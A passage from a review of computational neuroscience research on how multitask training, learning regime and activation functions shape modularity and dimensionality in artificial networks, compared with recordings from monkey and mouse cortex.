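| Split | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units assigned by their FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, even a search for the best way to divide the units raised the index only to 0.08. The search found no division of units that separated the tasks, but a rotation separated them fairly well. The general linear map should never score lower than the rotation, because every rotation is a linear map. Its slightly lower score in the softplus network therefore reflects an imperfect search.

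Tasks do overlap more in the tanh network than in the softplus network, though. If the two networks differed only by a rotation, undoing it would have brought the tanh network's index close to the softplus values.

The gain from a general linear map is also harder to interpret than the gain from a rotation. Suppose task A moves the activity along $(1, 0)$ and task B along $(1, 1)$. No rotation can put these directions on separate axes because they are 45 degrees apart, but a shear can. For any two directions that don't lie on the same line, there is a linear map that puts them on separate axes, so this test is lenient.

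Two findings suggest that it isn't trivial. First, the same procedure failed for tasks that share a computation. It could not separate decision 1 from its delayed version or from context decision 1, and the index was at most about 0.05 in either kind of network. Second, Saha and colleagues ran controls on ten tanh networks trained on the context-dependent decision task that Mante and colleagues gave their monkeys. Maps trained on the correct answers scored 0.26 on average, compared with 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers and less than 0.001 for random maps with the same amount of stretching.

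In those ten networks, a general linear map separated the motion decision from the colour decision, but sorting the units or rotating the activity did not. With 15 dimensions for each decision, removing the motion block reduced accuracy by about 39 per cent on motion trials and by less than 4 per cent on colour trials. Two decisions that alternate within one task therefore share more of their representation than Anti and decision 1 do, but they can still be partly separated.

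Saha and colleagues also used regression to find axes for motion and colour in the networks, as Mante and colleagues had done in the monkeys' cortex. The two axes were nearly perpendicular and predicted the strength of each signal well, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A direction from which a researcher can decode a variable may therefore contribute almost nothing to the network's decision, and the same could be true of axes found in the cortex.

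### When context-dependent tasks produce modules

The input can also determine whether modules form. *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2024) studied this in networks without recurrent connections. Its example of a context-dependent task is choosing fruit, where the right ripeness depends on whether the shopper wants to eat it now or later in the week. As with the dot task, a linear readout can't solve this if the representation keeps context and ripeness entirely separate.

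They distinguish three representations that would work. In an explicitly modular network, some units are active only in the "now" context and others only in the "later" context. An implicitly modular network uses a separate subspace for each context, but every unit may contribute to both, as in the rotated example. An unstructured network mixes the variables in many combinations without giving either context its own units or subspace.

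Johnston and Fusi's networks typically received three variables relevant to the decision, four irrelevant ones and a signal for one of two contexts. In some networks, each variable had its own input dimension. In others, the inputs were already mixed, and each input line represented one particular combination of values. Johnston and Fusi varied the amount of mixing and the number of tasks. Each task was a different way of sorting the stimuli into two classes in each context.

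Explicit modules emerged mainly when the input was low-dimensional and kept the variables separate. When the input was high-dimensional and mixed the variables, the networks became implicitly modular or unstructured, depending on how many tasks they learned. A likely reason is that a mixed input already contains the combinations of context and stimulus required by the readout, so the network has to build fewer of them by switching groups of units on and off.

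Modular networks learned a new context faster than unstructured networks if it was related to the old ones, but more slowly if it was unrelated. Johnston and Fusi's newer version, *When and why modular representations emerge* (2026), extends the result from context-dependent tasks to complex behaviour more generally. It also reports that modular networks quickly learn to produce new kinds of output.

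This may help explain the clusters in the twenty-task networks, which receive the rule and the stimuli through separate inputs. The prefrontal cortex gets much of its input from areas that have already processed and combined such information, so by Johnston and Fusi's account it should be less likely to form groups of neurons dedicated to one context. This is a loose extrapolation, because Johnston and Fusi's networks have no recurrent connections and their tasks don't require memory.

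The values that variables take together may matter too. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biological Inspired Representations* (2024) presents a theory in which units separate two variables if the variables are "range independent", which means roughly that each can reach its extreme values whatever the value of the other. This may be because a non-negative unit that carries the difference between two variables needs enough background activity to cover the case where one is at its lowest and the other at its highest. If that combination never occurs, the unit needs less background activity, and mixing the variables can take less activity than using separate units.

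The theory applies to recordings from the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in navigation, where experiments seemed to conflict over whether neurons mix information about location and reward. The same region could appear specialised in one experiment and mixed in another because location and reward ranged differently. The theory also implies that some neurons may mix variables because doing so requires less activity, whereas most researchers attribute mixed selectivity to the need for flexible readouts.

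### Neurons in the frontal eye field

Cortical neurons can't fire at negative rates, and firing uses energy. If these two constraints were enough to produce specialised units, neurons in the prefrontal cortex should resemble softplus units trained on the same tasks. Yang and colleagues tested this with Mante and colleagues' recordings from the frontal eye field, an area at the back of the prefrontal cortex that helps control eye movements.

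For the two context decisions, the neurons' FTV distribution had mostly one broad hump, whereas the jointly trained networks had three peaks. Yang and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how the monkeys and the networks had learned the tasks. An adult monkey learns a laboratory task after a lifetime of learning other things, and must do so without losing what it already knows.

A network that learns one task after another usually forgets the earlier ones, because training changes the weights they depend on. To prevent this, the group added a penalty to the error:

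$$L = L_{\text{task}} + c\sum_k \Omega_k\,(\theta_k - \tilde\theta_k)^2.$$

Here $\theta_k$ is a weight or other adjustable parameter, $\tilde\theta_k$ is its value at the end of the previous task, and $c$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. $\Omega_k$ measures how much changes in that parameter helped the network learn the earlier tasks. The penalty therefore discourages changes to parameters that mattered a lot for those tasks, while the others can still change as the network learns a new one.

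The networks trained on each task for 400,000 trials before moving to the next, except that they learned the two context decisions together at the end. The researchers had to make the decision tasks easier by increasing the differences between stimuli tenfold. With the penalty, the networks could still perform delayed Go after learning five more tasks, but they learned the context decisions much more slowly.

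In these networks, the FTV distribution for the context decisions had a strong central peak and only small peaks at the ends, much like the neurons' distribution. Learning the tasks in sequence wasn't enough to produce this shape, but the distribution changed markedly when the researchers also protected the old weights. Networks in which only some connections could change also had mainly one peak, which suggests that the important factor is a limit on how freely the network can reorganise.

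Yang and colleagues concluded that a brain may not find the best circuit for a new task, even after months of practice, because it also has to preserve old memories. They suggest that evolution and early development produce specialised circuits for computations that many behaviours share, while adult learning produces mixed selectivity.

The match is limited evidence for this account. Jointly trained tanh networks with gated units also had a single peak, though a narrower one, so the shape of the distribution isn't enough to determine how a network learned. Johnston and Fusi's results suggest that mixed inputs could have a similar effect.

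Noise can produce a central hump as well. Suppose a neuron has a task variance of 0.03 in one context and zero in the other, so its true FTV is 1. If noise adds 0.03 to both, the measured FTV is only

$$\frac{0.06 - 0.03}{0.06 + 0.03} \approx 0.33.$$

The group calculated FTV in the networks without noise, but this isn't possible for neurons. They reduced the effect of noise in the neural data by averaging over many trials and combining the 36 stimulus conditions into four, according to the direction of the motion and colour signals. They also shuffled the trials to estimate how much of the variance was noise. A fairer comparison would add similar noise to the networks and average their trials in the same way before computing FTV.

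### Across the mouse cortex

Much larger recordings now exist for mice. Posani, Wang and colleagues analysed more than 14,000 units from 43 regions of the mouse cortex in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (2024). The data came from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose members train mice on the same task. A mouse turns a small wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen and earn a reward.

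For each unit, the researchers estimated how strongly its activity depended on sensory, cognitive and movement variables. If a region contained specialised groups of neurons, their response profiles should form distinct clusters. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* reports clusters in the primary sensory areas, but one undefined cloud of profiles elsewhere. Regions with less specialised neurons had higher-dimensional representations. Even so, shattering dimensionality, which measures how well linear decoders can separate the conditions, was near its maximum in every region.

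*Nature* published the study in 2026, with "always high-dimensional" in the title changed to "highly separable". In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, senior author Stefano Fusi says that specialised neurons "are the exceptions".

The brain does show specialisation on a larger scale. The researchers could often tell which region a neuron came from by its response profile, although neurons within each region varied widely. Lorenzo Posani, one of the lead authors, compares this to a map of voters' opinions, where areas differ clearly on average but each contains a mixture of views. A 256-unit network has no separate regions, so its clusters may correspond better to whole cortical areas than to groups of neurons within one area. That would fit Yang and colleagues' suggestion that specialised circuits come from evolution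 and development.

The mouse results don't directly test whether neurons specialise in tasks, because the mice performed only one. A neuron that responds to both the image and the wheel in this task is a generalist by the researchers' measure, but it might be silent in a different task. In the network studies, units formed clusters because their activity differed across many tasks, and recordings from a single task can't show this. Fusi told the institute that the group would like to see whether what the brain has to do affects how specialised neurons are.

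Researchers also disagree about the evidence from single tasks. According to The Transmitter, those who think neurons are specialised cite a 2019 paper in *Nature* and a 2021 study in *eLife*, which reported neurons in the rat prefrontal cortex that respond to confidence and reward and fire only during decisions. Liam Paninski, the mouse study's other senior author, objects that such work typically relies on a single electrode, which can miss quieter neighbouring neurons with broader responses. The mouse recordings used probes with many electrodes, which should reduce this bias.

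Specialisation may require fewer connections between neurons, but more accurate ones. Saha and colleagues point out that when neurons are specialised, a downstream circuit needs connections only from those that serve its function. Anne Churchland, a neurobiologist who helped to generate the mouse data, thinks a less structured arrangement is easier to build because its connections don't have to reach precise targets.

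Specialisation can also exist in the cortex without specialised neurons, as it does in tanh networks. Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025), in *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, trained mice to compare two stimuli separated by a delay and report the answer after another delay. One subspace of the mice's neural activity processed stimuli and another maintained memories. During the trial, the first was reused for new stimuli and the second for different kinds of memory.

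This is closer to the shared motifs in multitask networks than to a set of dedicated cells, and it is compatible with Posani and colleagues' finding that most neurons are generalists. It doesn't yet establish the kind of causal separation that Saha and colleagues found in networks. Showing that would require removing the activity in one subspace throughout a trial while leaving the rest of the population's activity unchanged, which is much harder than silencing a group of neurons.

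## What makes a trained code high- or low-dimensional?

Two networks can perform the same task equally well with hidden codes of very different dimensionality. A high-dimensional code may keep nearly every distinction between the inputs, while a low-dimensional code may keep only those the task requires. Which kind forms depends partly on the tasks and partly on properties of the network, such as the strength of its connections before training.

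### Rich and lazy learning

In lazy learning, the hidden representation barely changes, and the network learns mostly by adjusting its readout. In rich learning, training reshapes the hidden representation to fit the task. Large random initial weights lead to lazy learning and small ones to rich learning, as Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield explain in *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2023).

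A linear network with two hidden units shows why. Each unit multiplies the input $x$ by an input weight $w$ and then by an output weight $a$. Both input weights start at $g$, and the output weights start at $g$ and $-g$, so the two units cancel and the output is zero. The correct output is $x$. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other weight of the same unit:

$$\Delta w \propto \text{error} \times a, \qquad \Delta a \propto \text{error} \times w.$$

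The first unit's weights therefore grow and the second unit's weights shrink, until the output is correct.

| Initial size of all weights | First unit's weights after training | Second unit's weights after training (size) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.025 | 9.975 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Learning stops once the error is gone. Removing the error takes only a 0.25% change in the hidden layer when the weights are strong, but a tenfold change when they are weak.

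If the input has a second feature that the task doesn't need, with the same initial input weights, the strong network ends up responding to both features almost equally. In the weak network, training raises the largest weight for the needed feature to 1 but leaves the weights for the other feature at about 0.1 or less. The needed feature then accounts for roughly 100 times as much of the hidden activity's variance, so the network has compressed the irrelevant feature mostly by not amplifying it.

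Only a nonlinear network can add dimensions. Each hidden unit of a lazy network applies $f$ to a random weighted sum of the inputs, which gives it nonlinear mixed selectivity. With enough such units, a linear readout can separate the four conditions of the dot task into any two groups. This expansion happens even when the task doesn't require it, and it roughly preserves which inputs resemble one another.

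The task limits how low-dimensional a rich code can be. Flesch and colleagues illustrate the rich and lazy regimes with the exclusive-or problem, which requires the same grouping of four conditions as the dot task. The hidden units' input weights came to point towards the four input patterns in the rich network but kept pointing in arbitrary directions in the lazy network, which learned much faster.

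Rich learning doesn't necessarily remove information that the task doesn't use. In *From lazy to rich to exclusive task representations in neural networks*, Farrell, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023) call a representation "exclusive" only if it isolates the information relevant to the task. They describe recurrent networks that kept the random part of their initial weights after training on tasks including a context-dependent decision. Learning added low-dimensional changes to this random background. A trained network can therefore have a code that is partly structured and partly random.

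Other properties of the network also affect dimensionality. Liu, Baratin and colleagues (2024) study the effect of the initial connections' structure in *How connectivity structure shapes rich and lazy learning in neural circuits*. In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, the size of the readout weights before training determines whether the output follows the directions of strongest activity (aligned) or lies at a steep angle to them (oblique). *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* (2026) treats the degree of rich learning as a continuous parameter and describes an abrupt transition to low-dimensional dynamics.

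### Many tasks on the same variables

A rich network trained on a single task may retain little information besides the answer. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, studied what happens when a network learns more tasks. Five underlying quantities, called latent variables, determine each of their stimuli. For a berry, such variables might include shape and colour.

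The network receives these variables only after another network has scrambled them into the activity of 500 units, which has a participation ratio of about 190. Each stimulus activates only about 4 per cent of the units. A linear decoder can classify the stimuli well from this code, but does much worse on stimuli from a region it wasn't trained on.

A feedforward network then learns $P$ binary classifications of the stimuli. Each task divides the five-dimensional space of latent variables with a flat boundary at a random angle. Johnston and Fusi applied two tests to the 50-unit layer just before the output. In the first, a decoder learns a new classification on half of the space and must apply it to the other half. The second is stricter because a linear regression trained on one half must recover the variables' actual values in the other.

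With one task, the code collapsed onto a line. With eight tasks, the decoder was more than 90 per cent accurate in the untrained half, and with nine, the regression's $r^2$ exceeded 0.8. The network had recovered the variables' values even though it was trained only on which side of each boundary a stimulus lay.

This code also made new tasks easier to learn. After the network had trained on ten tasks, a decoder reading its code could learn another classification from few examples almost as well as a decoder given the five variables themselves. It did nearly as well when all its examples came from one half of the space and the test stimuli came from the other.

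The reason is that answers to tasks on the same variables are correlated. To produce the answers, the readout needs hidden activity that varies with them, and gradient descent strengthens this activity. If $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between two tasks' directions in the space of latent variables, the correlation between their answers is

$$1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos\rho \;\approx\; \frac{2}{\pi}\rho.$$

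The approximation on the right has the same form as the correlations that a linear code of the variables would produce. With $D$ variables, the answers therefore span only about $\min(P, D)$ dimensions, however many tasks there are. In five dimensions, a typical $\rho$ is 0.45, which gives an exact correlation of 0.30 and an approximate one of 0.29. In two dimensions, a typical $\rho$ is 0.71, which gives an exact correlation of 0.50 and an approximate one of 0.45. The approximation is worse in two dimensions, which is consistent with Johnston and Fusi's finding that codes were less abstract when there were fewer variables.

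The result held under several changes to the training. When each task applied to only half of the stimuli, the network needed 14 tasks to pass both tests. When each training example gave the answer to only one task, it needed 11 tasks to pass the first test and 14 to pass the second. Networks trained by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards instead of correct answers, needed about 10 tasks, although they didn't always learn every task.

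However, the network has no rule input and produces answers to all its tasks at once. Unlike the networks of Yang and colleagues, it therefore doesn't need a control representation.

### A case with two variables

Suppose four berries have shape $a$ and colour $b$, each equal to +1 or −1, and the hidden layer copies the geometry of the correct answers exactly. If the only task is to sort the berries by shape, the code is two points on a line, and colour is lost. Adding a task that sorts them by colour turns the line into a square. A decoder that learns colour from the two round berries will then also work on the two long ones. More tasks of either kind stretch the square but add no dimensions.

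A task that depends on the combination, such as "eat round red berries and long blue ones", requires the product $ab$. If $n$ tasks depend on shape, $n$ on colour and $m$ on the product, then the distances between the berries' answers are, up to scale, those of the code

$$\left(a,\; b,\; e \cdot ab\right), \qquad e = \sqrt{m/n}.$$

This is the three-neuron code used earlier to compare measures of dimensionality. With four shape tasks, four colour tasks and one product task, $e$ is 0.5, so a colour decoder trained on berries of one shape still works on berries of the other. With equal numbers of the three kinds of task, $e$ is 1 and the decoder performs at chance on the other shape.

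Johnston and Fusi tested a similar mixture with five variables. Their "grid" tasks divided the space into chambers and randomly assigned each chamber to one of two classes. Networks trained only on grid tasks didn't develop a strongly abstract code. But when a network also learned 15 ordinary tasks, the code remained strongly abstract even with more than 45 grid tasks.

With only two variables, training on three times as many product tasks as colour tasks would destroy the abstraction. With five variables, the random grid tasks interfere less because they have little in common. Splitting each variable in two gives 32 regions. The class labels of these regions can vary along 31 independent directions, only five of which correspond to single variables. The ordinary tasks all strengthen those five directions, while the random grid tasks spread over all 31.

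Abstraction also depends on the input. When the input was so tangled that linear decoders did poorly even on familiar stimuli, the trained network still passed the classification test, but the regression was at chance. Johnston and Fusi suggest that a high-dimensional expansion may have to make the classes separable before training can compress the code into an abstract one.

### The activation function

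A hidden layer's geometry can differ from that of the correct answers, depending on the activation function. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of inputs into two classes. Both tanh and ReLU networks learned the task, but the tanh networks mostly kept the difference between the classes, while the ReLU networks kept more of the differences between clusters within each class. During training, other groupings of the clusters became harder to decode from the tanh networks and easier from the ReLU networks.

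The difference comes from how each unit learns. Its input weights change by

$$\Delta\mathbf{w} = \sum_i \epsilon_i\, f'(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i)\,\mathbf{x}_i,$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the error on input $i$ multiplied by the unit's output weight, and $f'$ is the slope of the activation function. A ReLU unit has a slope of 1 when it is active and 0 when it is silent, so it learns only from inputs that already activate it. If it happens to respond to just one of two clusters in a class at the start, training strengthens that preference.

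A tanh unit has its steepest slope at zero. Suppose one cluster gives it an input of 2 and another cluster of the same class gives it an input of 0.2. The slopes are about 0.07 and 0.96, so the unit learns much more from the second cluster, and its responses to the two clusters become more similar.

Alleman and colleagues then gave ReLU an upper limit of 1. The resulting networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks, even though their activity couldn't be negative. This may also help explain why Yang and colleagues' ReTanh units, which have the same limits, rarely formed clusters. Without an upper limit, different units can become increasingly selective for different inputs of the same class.

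The task can override this effect. When the classes formed an exclusive-or problem, neither type of network developed an abstract code in its one hidden layer. As Alleman and colleagues made the classes more linearly separable, tanh networks soon discarded most of the input's structure, while ReLU networks changed gradually. With enough noise during training, tanh networks also preserved the input's geometry. The difference between the two activation functions also appeared, to varying degrees, in deeper networks and in networks that classify photographs.

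### Expansion followed by compression

A recurrent network can expand a representation at one moment in a trial and compress it at another. In *Gradient-based learning drives robust representations in recurrent neural networks*, Farrell, Recanatesi and colleagues (2022) attribute these networks' robust representations to a balance between expansion and compression. An earlier version of the study appears in Farrell's thesis, *Revealing structure in trained neural networks through dimensionality-based methods* (2020). In the thesis, tanh networks receive a stimulus for one time step, run without input for nine more, and then classify the stimulus. The stimuli form clusters, and each cluster is randomly assigned to one of two classes.

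In the first experiment, the stimuli were high-dimensional, and a linear readout could have classified them from the start. Training still drew the network's representations of stimuli in the same class together. A new readout trained on 80 per cent of the clusters classified the rest perfectly. This shows that the network arranged the two classes consistently. It doesn't show that the network could classify unfamiliar clusters, because the network had already learned the held-out clusters, and classes were assigned at random.

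In the second experiment, 60 clusters lay on a plane, and no straight line could separate the classes. The initial recurrent weights now made a large difference. Strong random weights made the activity chaotic, meaning that small differences between stimuli grew over time. After training, such a network classified the stimuli almost perfectly, and the dimensionality of its code rose until about step 7, then fell until the response at step 10. Networks with weaker initial weights expanded the code less and made more errors.

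Compression didn't always follow expansion. When only two units received the input, the chaotic networks still learned the task but showed no clear compression phase, and their readouts generalised less reliably to other clusters. In the second experiment, halving the learning rate also made compression much weaker.

Farrell and colleagues report in their review that, for the high-dimensional stimuli, compression disappeared when the researchers replaced RMSprop, which adapts the step size for each weight, with plain stochastic gradient descent. The network then used a lazy solution. We therefore can't predict from the task alone whether a network will compress its code.

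### Seven tasks about one world

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested the effect of multiple tasks in transformers, the type of network behind language models. The simulated world consisted of 5,075 real cities. The seven tasks were geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities or whether two lines between cities cross. The networks received the cities' identification numbers and the answers to these questions, but never the cities' coordinates.

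Networks trained on different single tasks represented the cities very differently. For example, the distance task produced thread-like arrangements, while the angle task produced a surface. The arrangements looked more regular when networks were trained on two tasks. A network trained on all seven tasks showed a recognisable world map along its main axes of variation.

Park also compared networks that had no tasks in common, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which correlates two networks' tables of similarities between items. Average alignment rose when each network learned more than one task, and levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers. This fits Johnston and Fusi's explanation, since all the tasks share the coordinates. But Park didn't measure cross-condition generalisation, and high alignment doesn't by itself show that a code is abstract or low-dimensional.

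The network didn't reliably add new cities to its shared map. Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and trained the seven-task network further on questions about them. When this training included the distance task, errors in reading out the new cities' coordinates were nearly ten times as large as when it didn't. Including the new cities from the start removed the problem, so their unusual location wasn't the cause. The transformers were small and shared one architecture, but the result is a reason not to assume that an orderly representation will stay that way as learning continues.

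### Predictions for the cortex

Johnston and Fusi's theory makes the most specific predictions. If an animal learns several tasks that use three of a stimulus's five variables, its cortex should represent those three abstractly. The other two should still affect neural activity, but a decoder for them should generalise poorly. The animal should also learn new tasks faster if they depend on the three familiar variables. Training only on arbitrary groupings, like the grid tasks, should not produce this abstraction, but adding arbitrary groupings to ordinary tasks should largely preserve it.

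Rich and lazy learning make less clear predictions about the brain, because a brain has no single moment of initialisation. Farrell and colleagues suggest that a developing circuit with weak connections may resemble a rich network at the start of training, while an adult learning another task may have strong connections and so resemble a lazy one. If so, a monkey trained in adulthood could have a high-dimensional code even for a simple task. Individuals may also differ. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* uses rich networks to model people who carry over what they learned in one task to the next, and lazy networks to model people who keep tasks separate.

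Yang and colleagues suggest that neurons' activity has no upper limit in practice. If so, cortical codes should keep more of the input's structure than a task requires, as the codes of ReLU networks do. Farrell and colleagues' recurrent networks suggest that dimensionality may also rise and then fall within a trial, so averaging over the whole trial could hide both changes.

Some recordings fit the idea that areas differ in how much learning reshapes them. Farrell and colleagues' review cites evidence that neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, part of the parietal cortex, have a compressed code that reflects the categories the task requires and changes when those categories change. Neurons in the middle temporal area, which processes visual motion, keep a code that reflects the stimuli. In mice, activity across the cortex became lower-dimensional over days of training. *Orthogonal representations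 for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* found signs of rich learning in human parietal and prefrontal cortex.

None of this tests the prediction that adding tasks makes a code more abstract, because hardly any experiments have trained animals on more than two or three tasks. High dimensionality in one well-trained animal also isn't enough to tell whether learning was rich or lazy, since a rich network also needs extra dimensions when the correct response depends on a combination of variables. Recording from the same area before and after learning would help distinguish the two, because lazy learning should change the code little, while rich learning should remove distinctions that the task doesn't use.

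## How many dimensions does the monkey prefrontal cortex use for a task?

Some recordings from the monkey prefrontal cortex show nearly as many dimensions as the experiment could have revealed, while others show very few. The neuroscientist Earl Miller worked on studies that found each result, so the disagreement isn't simply between rival laboratories. In 2026, a team followed two monkeys from their first session on a new task and reported a high-dimensional code at the start and a lower-dimensional one some weeks later. Learning therefore explains part of the disagreement, but not all of it, because some well-trained monkeys also have high-dimensional codes.

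### Two accounts of the prefrontal code

Stefano Fusi, Miller and Mattia Rigotti are the best-known proponents of the view that prefrontal neurons mix all the information an animal might need. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) likens the area, on this view, to a nonlinear kernel, which spreads its inputs over more dimensions. Linear readouts can then separate the conditions in many ways, so the animal can adopt a new rule by changing a readout without changing the mixture.

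On the other account, prefrontal neurons become selective for whatever information the current task requires, as John Duncan proposed in *An adaptive coding model of neural function in prefrontal cortex* (2001). The population's activity then varies along only a few axes. Such a code resists noise and generalizes more easily to new stimuli, but little other information can be read out from it.

The accounts make different predictions about a feature that never matters, such as the width of a shape when only its outline helps to predict a reward. The width should stay readable in a general-purpose mixture, in case a later rule depends on it, but should be lost in an adaptive code.

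### A code close to the maximum

The best-known evidence for the first account comes from *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), in which Rigotti and colleagues analysed 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two pictures one after the other and had to remember both, in order, over a delay. In one version of the task, it then judged whether a second sequence matched the first. In the other, it looked at the two pictures in their original order. Four pictures, with no repeats within a sequence, gave 12 possible sequences and so 24 conditions across the two versions.

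These conditions allow up to 24 dimensions, if the count includes the points' distance from the origin. Storing the information takes far fewer. Neurons that only added separate effects of the task version, the first picture and the second picture could span just 8 dimensions: one for the average, one for the version and three for each picture. Rigotti and colleagues counted the groupings of conditions that a linear decoder could separate, and from this estimated a dimensionality close to the maximum. The neurons must therefore have combined the variables nonlinearly.

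When the monkeys made mistakes, the dimensionality fell sharply. A decoder could still identify the pictures on those trials, so the neurons apparently still encoded the remembered pictures but no longer encoded the combinations. This links high dimensionality to correct behaviour without showing that one causes the other. A lapse of attention, for example, could both lower the dimensionality and cause the mistake.

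Badre and colleagues cite a later study that also found near-maximal dimensionality in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. They describe another study in which the stimuli were vibrations that differed only in frequency. One axis could have represented frequency, but similar frequencies produced distinct activity patterns that spanned more than one axis.

Random wiring alone probably doesn't explain the mixture. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, examined recordings from monkeys that also had to remember two pictures. Simple models whose neurons receive fixed random inputs only partly explained the mixed selectivity. A model reproduced it better after rewiring inspired by Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together.

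Dang and colleagues found limited nonlinear mixed selectivity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, although there was more than in the posterior parietal cortex. The code could still be high-dimensional. Bernardi and colleagues point out that the linear part of single neurons' responses often dominates, and that an experimenter who studies one neuron at a time can easily miss small nonlinear parts that add dimensions across the population.

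### Abstract and high-dimensional at once

Bernardi and colleagues recorded from 414 neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex and 629 in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. On each trial, one of two monkeys saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. Every 50 to 70 trials, the correct action for all four images reversed without warning. After seeing one or more images under the new rules, the monkeys did better than chance on images they had not yet seen since the switch, so they had learned that the rules changed together.

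The researchers analysed only trials on which nothing on the screen showed the current set of rules, or context. Just before an image appeared, all three areas had an abstract code for context, meaning that a decoder trained to identify context in some conditions also worked in others. All three also had an abstract code for whether the previous trial had been rewarded. Only the two frontal areas had an abstract code for the previous action, although an ordinary decoder could also read it from the hippocampus.

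Context, reward and action together define eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Shattering dimensionality, the mean decoding accuracy over all 35 splits, was 0.75 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, 0.74 in the anterior cingulate and 0.70 in the hippocampus. These scores are only 0.07 to 0.12 above the 0.63 that a noiseless population encoding just one of the three variables would reach. Such a population would decode one split perfectly, classify 75 per cent of trials correctly for the 16 splits that mostly match it, and be at chance on the other 18.

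To test whether three separate variables could explain the scores, Bernardi and colleagues simulated populations in which the eight conditions formed the corners of a box, with one side per variable and no nonlinear mixing. They adjusted the side lengths until the three variables generalised as well as they did in the recorded neurons. In each area, the recorded neurons scored higher than all 100 simulated populations. The cortex therefore had extra dimensions on top of an abstract code, much like the code with $e=0.5$ in the three-neuron example.

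After the image appeared, shattering dimensionality rose to 0.88 or 0.89 in all three areas. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a decoder identified the context about 90 per cent of the time, but performed at chance on conditions it had not been trained on. Context stayed more abstract in the hippocampus. Bernardi and colleagues think the monkeys had to combine context with the image to choose an action, and any nonlinear combination adds dimensions.

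According to Badre and colleagues, an earlier version of the study also reported that dimensionality in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex peaked after the image appeared, then gradually declined almost to its between-trial level by the time of the response. The published version makes a more cautious claim. It uses 900-millisecond windows that include time after the decision, because the recordings held too little data to estimate dimensionality in the brief interval when the monkeys were probably deciding. Before the image appears, the eight conditions describe the previous trial, and afterwards they describe the current one. Part of the rise may therefore reflect the difference between a memory and a new stimulus.

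A different task gives some support for the later fall in dimensionality. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same. Prefrontal activity first represented the numbers together with details such as their order. It then represented the decision in a low-dimensional subspace that didn't depend on the numbers, and the code for "same" or "different" carried over to new pairs of numbers.

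The representation of context was also less abstract before trials on which Bernardi and colleagues' monkeys made mistakes. Cross-condition generalisation fell by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate, all significant. Ordinary decoding accuracy did not fall significantly. But in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex it fell by 0.063, almost as much as generalisation did, and the estimate was about three times as uncertain. The data therefore don't establish that mistakes accompany a loss of abstraction rather than a general loss of information about context.

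Training can produce a similar combination in an artificial network. Bernardi and colleagues trained a feedforward network on images of the digits 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was above 4. Only those two groupings had abstract codes in the last hidden layer, but a decoder could read out all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two groups of four, with a mean accuracy of 0.96. Reinforcement learning on a simulated version of the monkeys' task also produced an abstract code for context before the stimulus appeared, but only in some training runs.

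### Few dimensions for categories

*Gradual progression from sensory to task-related processing in cerebral cortex* (Brincat, Siegel and colleagues, 2018) reports a result closer to Duncan's account. Monkeys categorised a stimulus by either its colour or its motion, and a shape shown beforehand indicated which feature to use. The researchers compared six areas of the cortex.

Two visual areas, MT and V4, closely followed the physical stimulus. The lateral prefrontal cortex largely represented the rule, the motion category and the colour category. Three areas in between had mixtures of both kinds of information. Dimensionality fell progressively from the visual areas to the prefrontal cortex, where the differences between stimuli in the same category had mostly disappeared.

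Miller worked on both this study and that of Rigotti and colleagues. *As brain extracts meaning from vision, study tracks progression of processing* (Medical Xpress, 2018), his university's account of the work, suggests that prefrontal neurons use as many dimensions as the goal requires. This is plausible but hard to test without a way to calculate in advance how many dimensions a goal requires. In the picture task, for example, 8 dimensions would have been enough to store the sequence and the task version, but a downstream readout might have needed more to produce the right eye movements.

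### Learning one rule from the first session

Wójcik and colleagues recorded from one area while two monkeys learned a single rule, which avoided comparing different tasks. On each trial, a monkey saw a blue or green circle, followed by a square or a diamond. It received a reward when a square followed blue or a diamond followed green, but not for the other two combinations. This is an exclusive-or (XOR) rule, so neither colour nor shape predicted the reward by itself. It groups the conditions in the same way as the dot task. The shape could also be broad or narrow, but its width never affected the reward.

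The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen. They showed their learning by looking away early more and more often when no reward was coming. As they learned, a change of colour from the previous trial disrupted this behaviour more, but the effect of a change of shape did not grow. The researchers concluded that the monkeys came to treat colour as a context for interpreting shape.

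The team recorded 376 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex during this first experiment, starting with the first session, and divided the sessions into four stages. A second experiment, described below, added two new colours. The table shows how decoding changed between the first and last stages of each experiment.

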